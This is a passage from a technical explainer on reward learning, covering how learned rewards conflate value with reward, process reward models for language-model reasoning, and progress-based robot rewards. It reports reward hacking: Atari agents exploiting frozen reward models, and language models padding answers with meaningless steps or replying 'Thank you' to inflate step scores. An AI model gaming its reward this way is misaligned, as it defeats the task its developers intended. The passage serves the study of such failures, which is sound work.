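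The regret model also accounts for what can happen after a clip ends, but it scores the decisions in the clip, while the bootstrapped return also gives credit for a good starting position. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it starts two steps from the goal and moves one step away, and in another it starts ten steps away and moves one step closer. The bootstrapped returns are −1 − 3 = −4 and −1 − 9 = −10, so this model ranks the first clip higher, even though the agent made a mistake in it. The regret model ranks the second higher. If both clips start in the same state and outcomes are certain, the two models rank them the same way.

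### How a standard learner recovers value instead of reward

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues ask what happens when people choose by bootstrapped return but the learning algorithm assumes partial return. They start with the shortest possible clips. Two clips begin in the same state s₀ and last one step, one ending in state x and the other in state y. The reward depends only on the state, so both clips earn r(s₀), which cancels:

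P(the person chooses the clip ending in x) = logistic(V(x) − V(y))

The standard learner adds up its estimated reward r̂ over the states in each clip. Here r̂(s₀) cancels too, leaving

P(the person chooses the clip ending in x) = logistic(r̂(x) − r̂(y))

With unlimited data, the best-fitting r̂ makes these probabilities equal, so r̂(x) − r̂(y) = V(x) − V(y). If chains of such comparisons connect all the states, this equation holds for any two of them, so the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. This result, Theorem 2 of the paper, holds for any V, including one based on false beliefs.

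This is partly due to the comparisons themselves. Since r(s₀) cancels, the true reward affects the choices only through V, so even a learner that assumed bootstrapped return could recover only V from them. In longer clips, the rewards along the way also differ, while value is still counted only once, at the end. According to the paper, the standard learner then recovers a mixture of reward and value, which can be just as harmful by Theorem 1.

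Theorem 3 applies this result to the three-state world. If the person's value estimates are correct, the policy with the highest learned reward has a true average of −1, the worst possible, whenever

M > (1 + ε + ε²) / (1 − ε²)

This is a very weak condition. The trip to the terminal goal carries a penalty of 1, so M has to exceed 1 for the trip to be worthwhile. The condition requires M to exceed about 1.08 when ε is 1/15 and about 1.29 when ε is 1/5. So for small ε, the standard learner fails in almost every version of this world that has a goal worth reaching.

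With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the learned reward puts the instrumental goal 16.8 above the common state and only 2.1 below the terminal goal. No real dataset could establish these gaps exactly. The larger one means that a person would choose the common state over the instrumental goal about once in 19 million comparisons. But the agent still stays at the instrumental goal even if the learner greatly underestimates this gap. If the learner gets the 2.1 gap right, staying is best once the instrumental goal's learned reward exceeds the common state's by 0.14. For that, the learner only has to conclude that people prefer the instrumental goal to the common state about 54% of the time.

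### The ladder and the window

Marklund and colleagues find a practical example in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. The agents learned from recordings of an expert player and from a reward model trained on comparisons between 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the true game score, and in the others human contractors made them.

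Normally the reward model kept receiving new comparisons while the agent trained. In a separate test, Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent scored much worse than the original. As training went on, the model's predicted reward rose while the actual game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that the agents had found loopholes in the reward model, and they refer readers to videos of the behaviour.

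Marklund and colleagues describe what the agents were doing. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues read both cases as conflation of reward and value, because the reward model gave credit for being close to the terminal goals, the key and the suspect. The Private Eye agent sometimes did jump but missed the suspect, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses, a problem that Marklund and colleagues treat as separate.

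This reading fits the behaviour, but the cases are weak evidence that human foresight causes such traps. Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human comparisons, so the frozen models apparently learned from the program's comparisons. Those comparisons were based on scores, not on expectations about the future.

The reward model could also have learned to reward the ladder in another way. A comparison constrains only the total reward of a clip, so a model can assign some of it to the moments before the points arrive. Ibarz and colleagues say that poorly timed rewards made the models exploitable. Some runs also included automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above those of the barely trained agent, which would favour any place the expert passed through. The reward model can therefore reward promising states even when nobody has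 judged them promising.

A continuing task did not prevent the trap either. Marklund and colleagues explain that the agent can't earn more reward after completing the level, because that ends the game. But Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the ends of games from the agent, so one game ran straight into the next, which is essentially Knox and Stone's second remedy.

The runs with human contractors say more about people. Ibarz and colleagues had told the contractors to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they often seem to have judged what it would lead to:

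- In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. It sometimes paid the agent to drop the ball, because it could then get an easy hit on the restart.
- In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive.
- They preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Instead of encouraging exploration, this created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless behaviour.

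In Beamrider, on the other hand, human feedback worked better than feedback from the program, probably because the contractors' implicit shaping happened to help. The contractors also gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which was enough to hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward model. With continued feedback, an annotator can mark down a trick once the agent starts using it, and the model learns to stop rewarding it. This works if the annotator compares actual scores, because an agent standing on a ladder scores no points, but it may not work if the annotator judges by bootstrapped return. The top of the ladder is still a promising place after the agent has stood there for an hour, so the annotator would keep preferring it to most other places. More comparisons of the same kind only make the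 learned reward a more accurate copy of V, and Theorem 2 already assumes unlimited data. The annotator has to notice that the agent isn't making progress, which is difficult in a 1.7-second clip.

### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy propose learning two functions from the same choices, a reward r and a value V, and then training the agent on r alone. The two can be separated because when two clips end in the same state, V(s_T) cancels and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Once these comparisons have determined r, comparisons between clips that end in different states can be used to learn V. The person's beliefs about the future affect only V, which isn't used to train the agent.

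Their alignment theorem gives conditions under which this works. It assumes that a reward function can express what the person ultimately wants, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future imagined after it. Under these assumptions, if functions r and V together reproduce the person's choices between clips, r ranks long-run outcomes as the person does. The imagined future can be unrealistic, but the effects of any clip must eventually fade in it. This rules out some cases of permanent damage, although the paper shows how to handle certain exceptions by adding fictitious states.

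In a simulation, two artificial choosers both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around, so it also gave the other corners a high value. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. Even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. Marklund and Van Roy had made learning harder in that test by excluding pairs of clips with the same last state. Using only such pairs sped up learning, while larger values slowed it.

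They argue that a learner based on advantage can't make this separation. Suppose the person who believes in wrap-around judges each action by its advantage. They will rate walking into the left wall highly, because they expect the robot to come out near the treasure. If the learner's model treats the wall as solid and assumes the person does too, it can explain the high rating only by a large reward for walking into the wall. The resulting agent follows the policy that would be best if the person's beliefs were true. This matters most when people turn to an AI system because they don't know the best course of action themselves.

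The table summarises Marklund and Van Roy's analysis of what a learner recovers with unlimited data. "Yes" means the learned reward agrees with the person's goals, and "no" means it may not.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
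| Advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped learner does at least as well as the others in every row. But like the others, it fails when people choose by advantage and have wrong beliefs, so separating goals from beliefs depends on how people choose.

Marklund and Van Roy support their model with proofs and simulated choosers, not with human choices. They cite experiments by Christiano and colleagues (2017) in which learned reward functions reflected anticipated reward, but the regret model predicts that too. Human data from the delivery game support the regret model, though they mainly show that it performs better than partial return. The dog-training experiments give each model only limited support. About half of the participants judged whether a step was correct, which is close to advantage, while the other half judged whether a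 tile was allowed, which is neither advantage nor a forecast.

A designer can partly avoid the question by choosing the comparisons carefully. Marklund and Van Roy credit Knox and colleagues with observing that value cancels when two clips end in the same state. If the clips also start in the same state and outcomes are certain, partial return, regret and bootstrapped return all predict the same choice, so the standard learner's assumption is correct under any of them. These comparisons still don't determine the overall level of the rewards, and they are hard to obtain outside small grids because two recordings of a robot or a conversation almost never end in the same state.

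## Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

People made most of the forecasts in the last two sections. When a language model solves a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can make the forecast instead. It cuts the solution off partway, has a model finish it many times, and calculates the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. Developers have used these fractions as rewards for individual steps of reasoning.

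Reasoning fits the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning well. The state is the problem plus everything the language model has written so far, and each action adds a step, usually one line. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same setup with single tokens as actions. Adding a given line to a given text always produces the same result, so the only randomness is in the language model's choices. The true reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

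That reward is reliable, but it arrives only once and doesn't show which steps helped. A process reward model gives denser feedback by scoring every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct. Human annotators labelled steps this way for the PRM800K dataset, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) says that reward models for reasoning are typically trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Other process reward models estimate how likely the solution is to end in a correct answer, and only these scores are value estimates. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes how to compute them. A model samples N continuations from a given point, and the step's score is the fraction that reach the known answer.

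Whether a step is correct and how much it changes the chance of success can differ a lot. Restating the question is correct but doesn't change the chance of success, and a valid line of algebra can lead to a dead end. A slip does little harm if the model is likely to correct it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model may even need trivial, repetitive or incorrect steps to find the answer, so step rewards should aim to improve the final result rather than grade each line.

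Some labels sound like judgements of a step's correctness but depend on what comes after the step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations and labelled a step correct if any of them succeeded. If each continuation succeeds a quarter of the time, the step is labelled "correct" with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%.

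A score based on continuations also depends on which model writes them. For a solver μ, let V^μ(s) be its chance of success from state s, and Q^μ(s,a) its chance after taking step a from s. The advantage of the step is A^μ(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − V^μ(s). The optimal values used in most of the earlier examples would hardly distinguish good steps from bad ones here. A perfect solver could recover from almost any bad reasoning by starting again, so V* would be close to 1 nearly everywhere.

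### Adding up forecasts

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, which is a mistake if each reward is a forecast of the same final result. Suppose a model starts with a 0.5 chance of solving a problem. The table compares three responses, with no discounting.

| Response | Scores after each step | True reward | Sum | Last score minus 0.5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 0.6, 0.9, 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
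| Eight idle steps, no answer | 0.55 each time | 0 | 4.4 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Solution with a poor start | 0.3, 0.7, 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The sum favours the idle response, even if we add the true reward of 1 to each correct solution. It counts one possible success eight times, as V* did for the agent waiting in square B. The change in score counts each improvement only once, so it ranks both solutions above the idle response. The minimum correctly ranks the direct solution above the idle response but puts the solution with a poor start last.

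Even using the change in value gives the idle response too high a score. The model has stopped without an answer, and an end state needs a value of 0, as in shaping, so the total change should be −0.5.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still uses such a sum. It defines a step's reward as the probability of a correct final answer and scores the whole response by a weighted sum of these rewards, in which each step's weight is γ times the next step's. With γ = 0.9, the direct solution scores 2.30 and the idle response scores 3.13.

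### The performance difference lemma

Changes in value also work as rewards when they come from a solver that is far from optimal. This follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002.

Suppose one policy, π, takes the actions, while the values are those of another policy, μ. An episode has H steps and no discounting. On average over the possible next states s′, the advantage of a step is

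A^μ(s,a) = r + V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s)

Adding this up over an episode gives

[r₁ + V^μ(s₂) − V^μ(s₁)] + [r₂ + V^μ(s₃) − V^μ(s₂)] + … + [r_H + 0 − V^μ(s_H)]

The intermediate values cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving r₁ + … + r_H − V^μ(s₁). If J(π) is the expected return of π from the start, and J(μ) that of μ, then taking averages gives the lemma:

expected sum of A^μ when π acts = J(π) − J(μ)

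J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so any change to π that increases its total of A^μ increases its true return by the same amount. In the example, where J(μ) = 0.5, every correct solution has a total of 0.5 and every failure −0.5, however many steps they take.

### How far an estimated advantage can be trusted

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, use the lemma to prove that the advantage of any policy can serve as the reward. Their Theorem 6 also covers estimates. It involves four quantities:

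- ε_stat is the average squared error of the estimated advantage on some set of reference data.
- C measures how badly that data can miss what a policy does. It is the largest factor by which any policy could visit some state and action more often than the data does.
- ε_alg is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible total under the estimated reward.
- H is the number of steps.

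The trained policy's true return is then below the optimum by at most

2H√(C × ε_stat) + ε_alg

The proof compares the trained policy with the best one. Replacing the exact advantage with the estimate changes each policy's total by at most H√(C × ε_stat), and counting this error once for each policy gives the factor of 2. Imperfect training adds at most ε_alg to the gap between them.

For language models this bound gives little practical assurance. With ten steps, C = 4 and a typical error of 0.01 in each advantage, it allows a loss of 0.4 on a scale where the best possible return is 1. Realistic values of C are far larger. If each of the ten steps has 100 plausible versions, there are 10²⁰ possible solutions, and training can steer the model towards one that the data never covered. Jia and colleagues also note that when the state contains all the text so far, covering the states is essentially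 as hard as covering whole solutions. The theorem shows that the exact advantage is a sound target, but a model can still exploit errors in a learned estimate of it.

### Action values without loops

Theorem 7 is the corresponding warning about action values. For some task and policy μ, training on Q^μ reduces the true return by at least 1/3, when no return can exceed 1. The proof uses a two-step task. The agent first moves to state b or state c and receives no reward. It can then collect 1 or 0 in b, and 2/3 or 1/2 in c. The policy μ goes to b but would choose the worse option in either state, so it collects 0.

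| Best route through | True return | Sum of Q^μ | Sum of A^μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q^μ goes to c and gets a third less than the best possible return. Q^μ gives no value to moving to b because μ would not collect the reward available from there. The sum of A^μ equals the true return because J(μ) is 0.

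An agent can either add up the optimal advantage or act greedily on it, but the advantage of a poor policy is reliable only if the agent adds it up over the whole episode. At the start of the same example, A^μ is 0 for b and 1/2 for c, so a greedy agent wrongly goes to c.

Using exact optimal values as rewards can fail too. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, which ends the episode, or wait and collect 0.6 on the next step. Taking the 1 has a Q* of 1. Waiting has a Q* of 0.6, and so does collecting the 0.6 afterwards, for a total of 1.2. An agent rewarded with Q* therefore waits. The agent never repeats a state, so banning repeated states would not help.

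There is a special case in which adding up exact Q* is safe. Every episode must have the same number of steps, each step must have a certain result, and the true reward must come only at the end. Along an optimal path, Q* then equals the best achievable reward at every step. On any other path it never exceeds that number, and at the last step it equals the lower reward the agent actually gets, so the total is smaller. (Random results would not change the conclusion. With k steps left, the best total of Q* from any state is k times V*.)

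Reasoning meets two of these conditions, but the length of a response varies. With perfect scores, a correct solution in three steps totals 3, and the same solution padded to twelve steps totals 12. Making every response the same length would not be enough, because real step scores are values for an imperfect solver. The example with b and c has a fixed length, certain results and a reward only at the end, yet maximizing the sum of Q^μ still leads to the wrong route.

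### What models learn from summed scores

Gao and colleagues tested the sum of the step scores as a reward by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems with PPO and measuring its accuracy on the MATH benchmark. In one condition the model received a reward only for a correct final answer, and in another it also received the process reward model's score for every step. Accuracy rose from 24.90% to 30.58% with the final-answer reward alone, but with the summed scores added, it had fallen to 11.16% after the first pass through the data.

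The model had learned to write more steps. One response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence had a few sensible lines followed by a long series of steps, each containing a single word or an emoji. Its total reward was 146.42, while a correct answer was worth only 5. The meaningless steps had low scores, around 0.13 for the word "nothing", but 39 such steps add up to more than the reward for a correct answer. More accurate scores would not have removed the incentive, because a model still has some chance of success after a meaningless step, so an accurate value estimate would also be positive.

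Gao and colleagues added repeated or meaningless steps to a correct solution and compared the total scores. The padded version could still score higher than the original under two common ways to discourage long responses: a fixed penalty per step, and dividing the total by the number of steps.

Scores for correctness cause the same trouble when training adds them up. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K, so it scores correctness rather than value. When they used the summed scores to train a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

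The paper analyses a nine-step solution in which the first three steps plan the work and get high scores, while some of the later steps contain errors and get negative scores. Training on the sum of these scores makes the planning steps more likely and the flawed steps less likely, until the model plans without solving anything. This collapse is therefore evidence that positive scores for steps are dangerous whenever the model controls the number of steps, rather than evidence about conflating reward with value.

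The same scorer was useful when it was used only to choose among responses. Given 1,024 attempts at each MATH problem by another model, it picked a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for choosing the most common answer. Picking the response with the best score is a greedy choice, and having more steps does not in itself raise a response's score as long as that score is not a sum over steps. Cheng and colleagues gave most weight to the worst step in each response.

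### Caps, differences and the minimum

Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. Steps that score below the threshold get a negative reward and all others get 0, so adding unnecessary steps can't raise the total.

The second, Delta, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, which is the opposite direction from the progress in the first table. The exceptions are the last step, which gets no step reward, and the one before it, which keeps its full score. For the scores 0.6, 0.9 and 1, the rewards are −0.3, 0.9 and 0.

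The negative reward for the first step doesn't penalize the model for improving, because PPO credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. The first step gets −0.3 + 0.9 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.9, which are their own scores. The second step's high score is subtracted from the first step's reward, before the model has chosen the second step. Under Delta, each step is therefore credited with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, much like choosing greedily by Q*, and extra steps don't build up a larger total.

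If ordinary progress were used instead, the credit from any step onwards would add up to the final score minus the score just before that step. That earlier score doesn't depend on which step the model then chooses, so the model could learn only from the final score, which the final-answer reward already provides.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get 0. If the scores are 0.9, −0.4 and 0.7, the first two steps each get −0.4 and the third gets 0. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the rest, so the usual code can still sum the weighted scores.

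| Reward during training | Gao and colleagues, MATH accuracy | Cheng and colleagues, average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 39.5 |
| Final answer only | 30.58 | 48.3 |
| Final answer and summed scores | 11.16 | about 30 |
| Final answer and Clip | 30.30 | – |
| Final answer and Delta | 30.68 | – |
| Final answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | – |
| Minimum only | – | 49.3 |
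| Minimum, with final answers for a tenth of problems | – | 53.3 |

The columns come from different models and tests, so scores are comparable only within a column. In the first column, the repairs mostly undo the damage, and the best combination gains less than one percentage point over the final-answer reward. Gao and colleagues repeated that combination on five other Qwen models. When the models sampled their answers at random, the combination beat the final-answer reward on MATH for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When they always chose the most likely next token, it did slightly worse for one of the six.

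In the second column, the minimum alone does about as well as the final-answer reward, and it reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in around 30% of the training steps. The combined method scored 53.3, 5 points above the final-answer reward, but 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of only 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5% and the final-answer reward scored 60%. The combined method also came first on both of the other base models, beating the final-answer reward by 2.7 and 3.8 points, so there is better evidence that it helps than of how much it helps.

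Taking the minimum works for correctness scores, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof, but it is a poor way to combine value estimates. In the first table, the solution with a poor start scored lower than the idle response because its chance of success was once 0.3, even though it reached the right answer. On hard problems, nearly every successful solution starts with a low chance of success.

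Using the minimum doesn't permanently prevent exploitation either. In the runs that didn't check any final answers, the model's accuracy fell sharply at training step 270 while its predicted reward rose. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right and has no information about whether more text will follow, so it scores a pleasantry as the harmless beginning of a longer response. This is similar to the shaping example, where a bad exit kept a high potential. Checking the final answer for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems removed most of this incentive.

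### Whose progress should the reward measure?

The performance difference lemma implies that the advantage of any policy μ is a safe reward if training sums it over the steps, but not every policy's advantage is useful. If μ can never solve the problem, V^μ stays at 0 until the answer appears, so A^μ is just the final-answer reward. The intermediate steps also get no reward if μ can always solve the problem from any step, because V^μ then stays at 1 until the answer.

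Setlur and colleagues point out that the obvious choice for μ, the model in training, adds no information. A policy gradient method makes a step more likely if solutions that include it turn out better than the average from the same point, and that comparison already estimates the model's own advantage. Adding α times the same advantage multiplies the update by 1 + α without changing its direction.

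They therefore measure progress under a separate model, the prover. If π is the model in training and μ the prover, each step gets the score

Q^π(s,a) + α × A^μ(s,a)

The first term comes from the final-answer reward. The second can credit a good step even in a solution that fails, which makes the model more likely to take that step again.

A good prover has to distinguish better from worse steps among those the model produces. One way to build such a prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. This raises a success chance of q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows the gap between a better and a worse step on a hard problem and on an easier one.

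| Success chances after the two steps | Gap at K = 1 | Gap at K = 4 | Gap at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A stronger prover helps on the hard problem up to a point, but on the easier one it succeeds whether or not the step is good. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the model's improvement for an idealised algorithm. The bound rises with the spread of the prover's advantages and falls if the prover and the model disagree too much about which steps are good. A prover weaker than the model can therefore still help improve it.

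The first test was a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens. With exact values and a suitable prover, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations and needed about a tenth as many samples as it did with the final reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave no such benefit.

The main experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. A third model learned to predict the prover's values from over 300,000 partial solutions, with 20 continuations sampled from each. For both sizes, training with the combined score gave more than 7% higher test accuracy than training with the final-answer reward, and reached the same accuracy in about one-sixth as many training iterations. That comparison leaves out the around six million continuations sampled to train the predictor. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best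 prover for both sizes.

Jia and colleagues present Theorem 6 as support for this approach, but the theorem matches it only loosely. If training added up the exact A^μ over all later steps, the total would be the true return minus a constant, and would lead to the same changes on average as the final-answer reward. In the formula that Setlur and colleagues derive, each step gets only its own A^μ, so the prover can add something beyond the final-answer reward, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

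In the example with b and c, if the model already makes the better choice in both states, moving to b scores 1 + α × 0 and moving to c scores 2/3 + α × 1/2. The wrong move, to c, therefore scores higher once α exceeds 2/3. Setlur and colleagues found that α = 5 worked best for the smaller Gemma model and α = 3 for the larger one. They do warn, on theoretical grounds, against provers that rank steps very differently from the model, as μ does here, and the gains on MATH suggest that their provers mostly did not rank steps that way.

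Models trained with Q^μ in place of A^μ began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and were often wrong. Asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 could form, one answered 104,005 instead of 12,650. A strong prover can solve the problem with or without such a line, so the line has a high Q^μ but an A^μ of about 0.

This failure occurs because the algorithm samples only a few of the possible next steps during training. If almost every step earns a large positive score, whatever the model happens to write becomes more likely, and a harmless opening line can become the model's usual choice before it finds anything better. The failure would not occur if the algorithm could compare every possible next step, since Q^μ and A^μ differ by the same amount for all of them. Adding scores over time is not the cause either, because the formula credits each step with only its own Q^μ.

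Using values to search for an answer raises a similar problem. A search that keeps a limited number of partial solutions may compare steps that start from different texts. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 can then score higher than one that raises it by 0.20, because it started from a more promising text. Including the prover's advantage in the score made the search over 8% more accurate than generating complete solutions and picking one with an outcome reward model.

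### Final answers and step scores in 2026

Setlur and colleagues report that, before these experiments, process reward models trained on automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, which developed the reasoning model R1, listed these models among its unsuccessful attempts. *ConsensusBench* (2026) still calls methods that reward the whole solution by its outcome the dominant paradigm for training language models to reason.

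The main theorem of Jia and colleagues, which concerns learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes, gives this preference some support. If the recordings cover the relevant states well enough, learning from total rewards instead of a true reward at each step increases the data needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. Any larger gap in practice would then be due to the algorithms. The coverage condition is again hard to meet when every new line of text creates a new state.

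Recent methods mostly keep the final check and add step scores to it. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the difficulty as adding step feedback without losing the reliability of the check, since a learned scorer can be biased and exploitable. Posterior GRPO, a method in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, rewards the quality of the reasoning behind a computer program only if the program is correct. Under that rule, the idle response in the first table would receive no reward. *ConsensusBench* splits the outcome into intermediate results that a program can check, instead of judging quality. If each result is rewarded only once, repeating it brings no further reward.

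Other work derives step scores from final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to label each step and then judge whether the whole solution is correct, and rewards only the final judgement. This training also improves the model's ability to check steps. The paper describes process reward models as central to assigning credit within long responses, in reasoning and in agents that take a series of actions.

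The comparisons by Gao, Setlur and Cheng and their colleagues are weak evidence about such agents, or about the largest current models, because their reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters on mathematics problems with short, checkable answers. In a longer task, a single reward at the end carries less information about each step, which favours step scores. But a longer task also gives the model more opportunity to pad its reasoning, and the bound in Theorem 6 grows with the number of steps.

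Value-based scores also require repeated attempts from the same point. A program can copy a half-finished solution and have a model complete it 20 times. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that a robot generally can't retry this way, because nobody can return the physical world to an earlier state at will.

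## Robots rewarded for estimated progress

A kitchen has no built-in way to measure whether a robot has wiped the table, whereas a video game has a score and a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) explains that designing a robot's reward takes repeated rounds of training and patching, and that even a perfectly defined reward is hard to measure in the real world. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, but judging cleanliness requires other evidence.

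A person can watch the robot and report at the end whether it succeeded. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this signal doesn't show whether an action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. Many developers therefore reward the robot for estimated progress. A model receives camera images and a goal, usually a sentence, and predicts how much of the task is done or how many steps remain. A robot can rarely retry from the same state, so developers train the model on recordings. Each frame of a successful recording can be labeled automatically with the time left until the end. Using this label assumes that later frames are closer to the goal, which is true when the robot succeeds smoothly but not when it drops the object and starts again.

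Two earlier projects showed how far such estimates could generalise. *VIP* (2022) trained an image representation only on videos of people, and the distance in that representation between the current image and a goal image could serve as a reward for new robot tasks. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) introduced GVL, which prompts a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) to estimate the progress in each frame of a video. GVL shuffles the frames first so that the model must judge progress from their content instead of giving later frames higher numbers. Without any robot training, GVL produced useful estimates for more than 300 real-world tasks.

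### Practising with steps to go

In a project completed at Google DeepMind in 2024, Ghasemipour and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on recordings of robots doing tasks, mostly under human control. The model learned to imitate the recorded action and to predict how many steps remained until the recording reached its goal. One of their test beds was LanguageTable, where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. For the 181,020 recordings in the simulated version, the model gives a probability to each of 50 ranges between 0 and 100 steps. The average of this distribution, d(o,g), is the expected number of steps from image o to goal g.

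The robots then practise without a person controlling their movements. After each action, the reward is the fall in the estimate:

reward = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

An action that reduces the estimate from 12 steps to 10 earns 2, and dropping an object usually earns a negative reward. A frozen copy of the model calculates these rewards, so the policy's training doesn't change them. The same estimate, d, is used to detect success, and the episode ends when d falls to a very small number of steps. Episodes also end at a time limit or when a person stops them. Ghasemipour and colleagues found detecting success this way much more reliable than also training the model to classify images as success or failure. If episodes didn't end on success, they note, much of the data would show a robot idle after finishing its task.

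| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks, a tenth of the recordings | 45% | 75% | 10% more robot time |
| Real blocks, 20% or 80% of the recordings | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 20 hours |
| Simulated blocks, after training on real ones | 22% | 59% | 3% more episodes |
| Real robots, artificial banana instead of blocks | 63% | 85% | about 8 hours |

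In the first row, using eight times as many recordings but no practice raised success only to 60%. During practice with real blocks, one person supervised three or four robots, mainly retrieving fallen blocks and reshuffling the table. The banana is the hardest test of the estimate, because neither the policy nor the reward model had seen one on the table. The robot learned to push it at the middle or the tips to keep it from spinning.

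These gains depend on a good estimate of progress. When Ghasemipour and colleagues calculated rewards with a model whose vision and language parts had not been trained together, practice helped much less. With 80% of the recordings, that model produced worse policies than PaLI did with 20%.

### Why the robot does not hover near the goal

The robot is rewarded for changes in the estimate d, so it gets no reward for waiting near the goal. Suppose it starts ten steps away and each correct action reduces d by 1. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Ghasemipour and colleagues used, finishing gives a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. Stopping one step short gives about 6.1, however long the robot waits there.

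The formula differs slightly from potential-based shaping, because it doesn't discount the second estimate. Let V = −d, which is the value function for a reward of −1 per step under the policy that produced the recordings. Then

V(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ) = [γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)] + (1 − γ)V(oₜ₊₁)

The bracket is the usual shaping term, which can't guide the robot when there is no true reward, so only the last term guides it. That term adds a tenth of the current value, 0.1 × V, to the reward at every step. Because V is negative until the robot reaches the goal, each step in effect carries a penalty of a tenth of the remaining steps, so the robot can't accumulate positive reward anywhere.

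Ghasemipour and colleagues point out that this term also keeps the robot in situations the recorded policy handled well. This helps when the recordings are good, but it also means that d measures how long the recorded policy would take, which may be much longer than necessary.

Another way to discourage hovering is to reward the robot with the progress estimate itself, minus a fixed penalty for each step. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model of the same name that predicts progress from 0 to 1 and, separately, the probability of success. When real robots practice, the reward at each step is the predicted progress minus 1. When the success probability exceeds 0.6, the episode ends and the 1 is not subtracted for that step. A robot hovering at 0.9 therefore loses 0.1 per step until it finishes.

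### Everything rests on the last image

Neither method can tell a real success from an image that resembles one. Suppose the instruction is to put the red cup on a shelf, and a progress model gives these three invented series of readings:

| What the robot does | Progress readings | Sum of readings | Last minus first | Progress minus 1 per step, with early ending |
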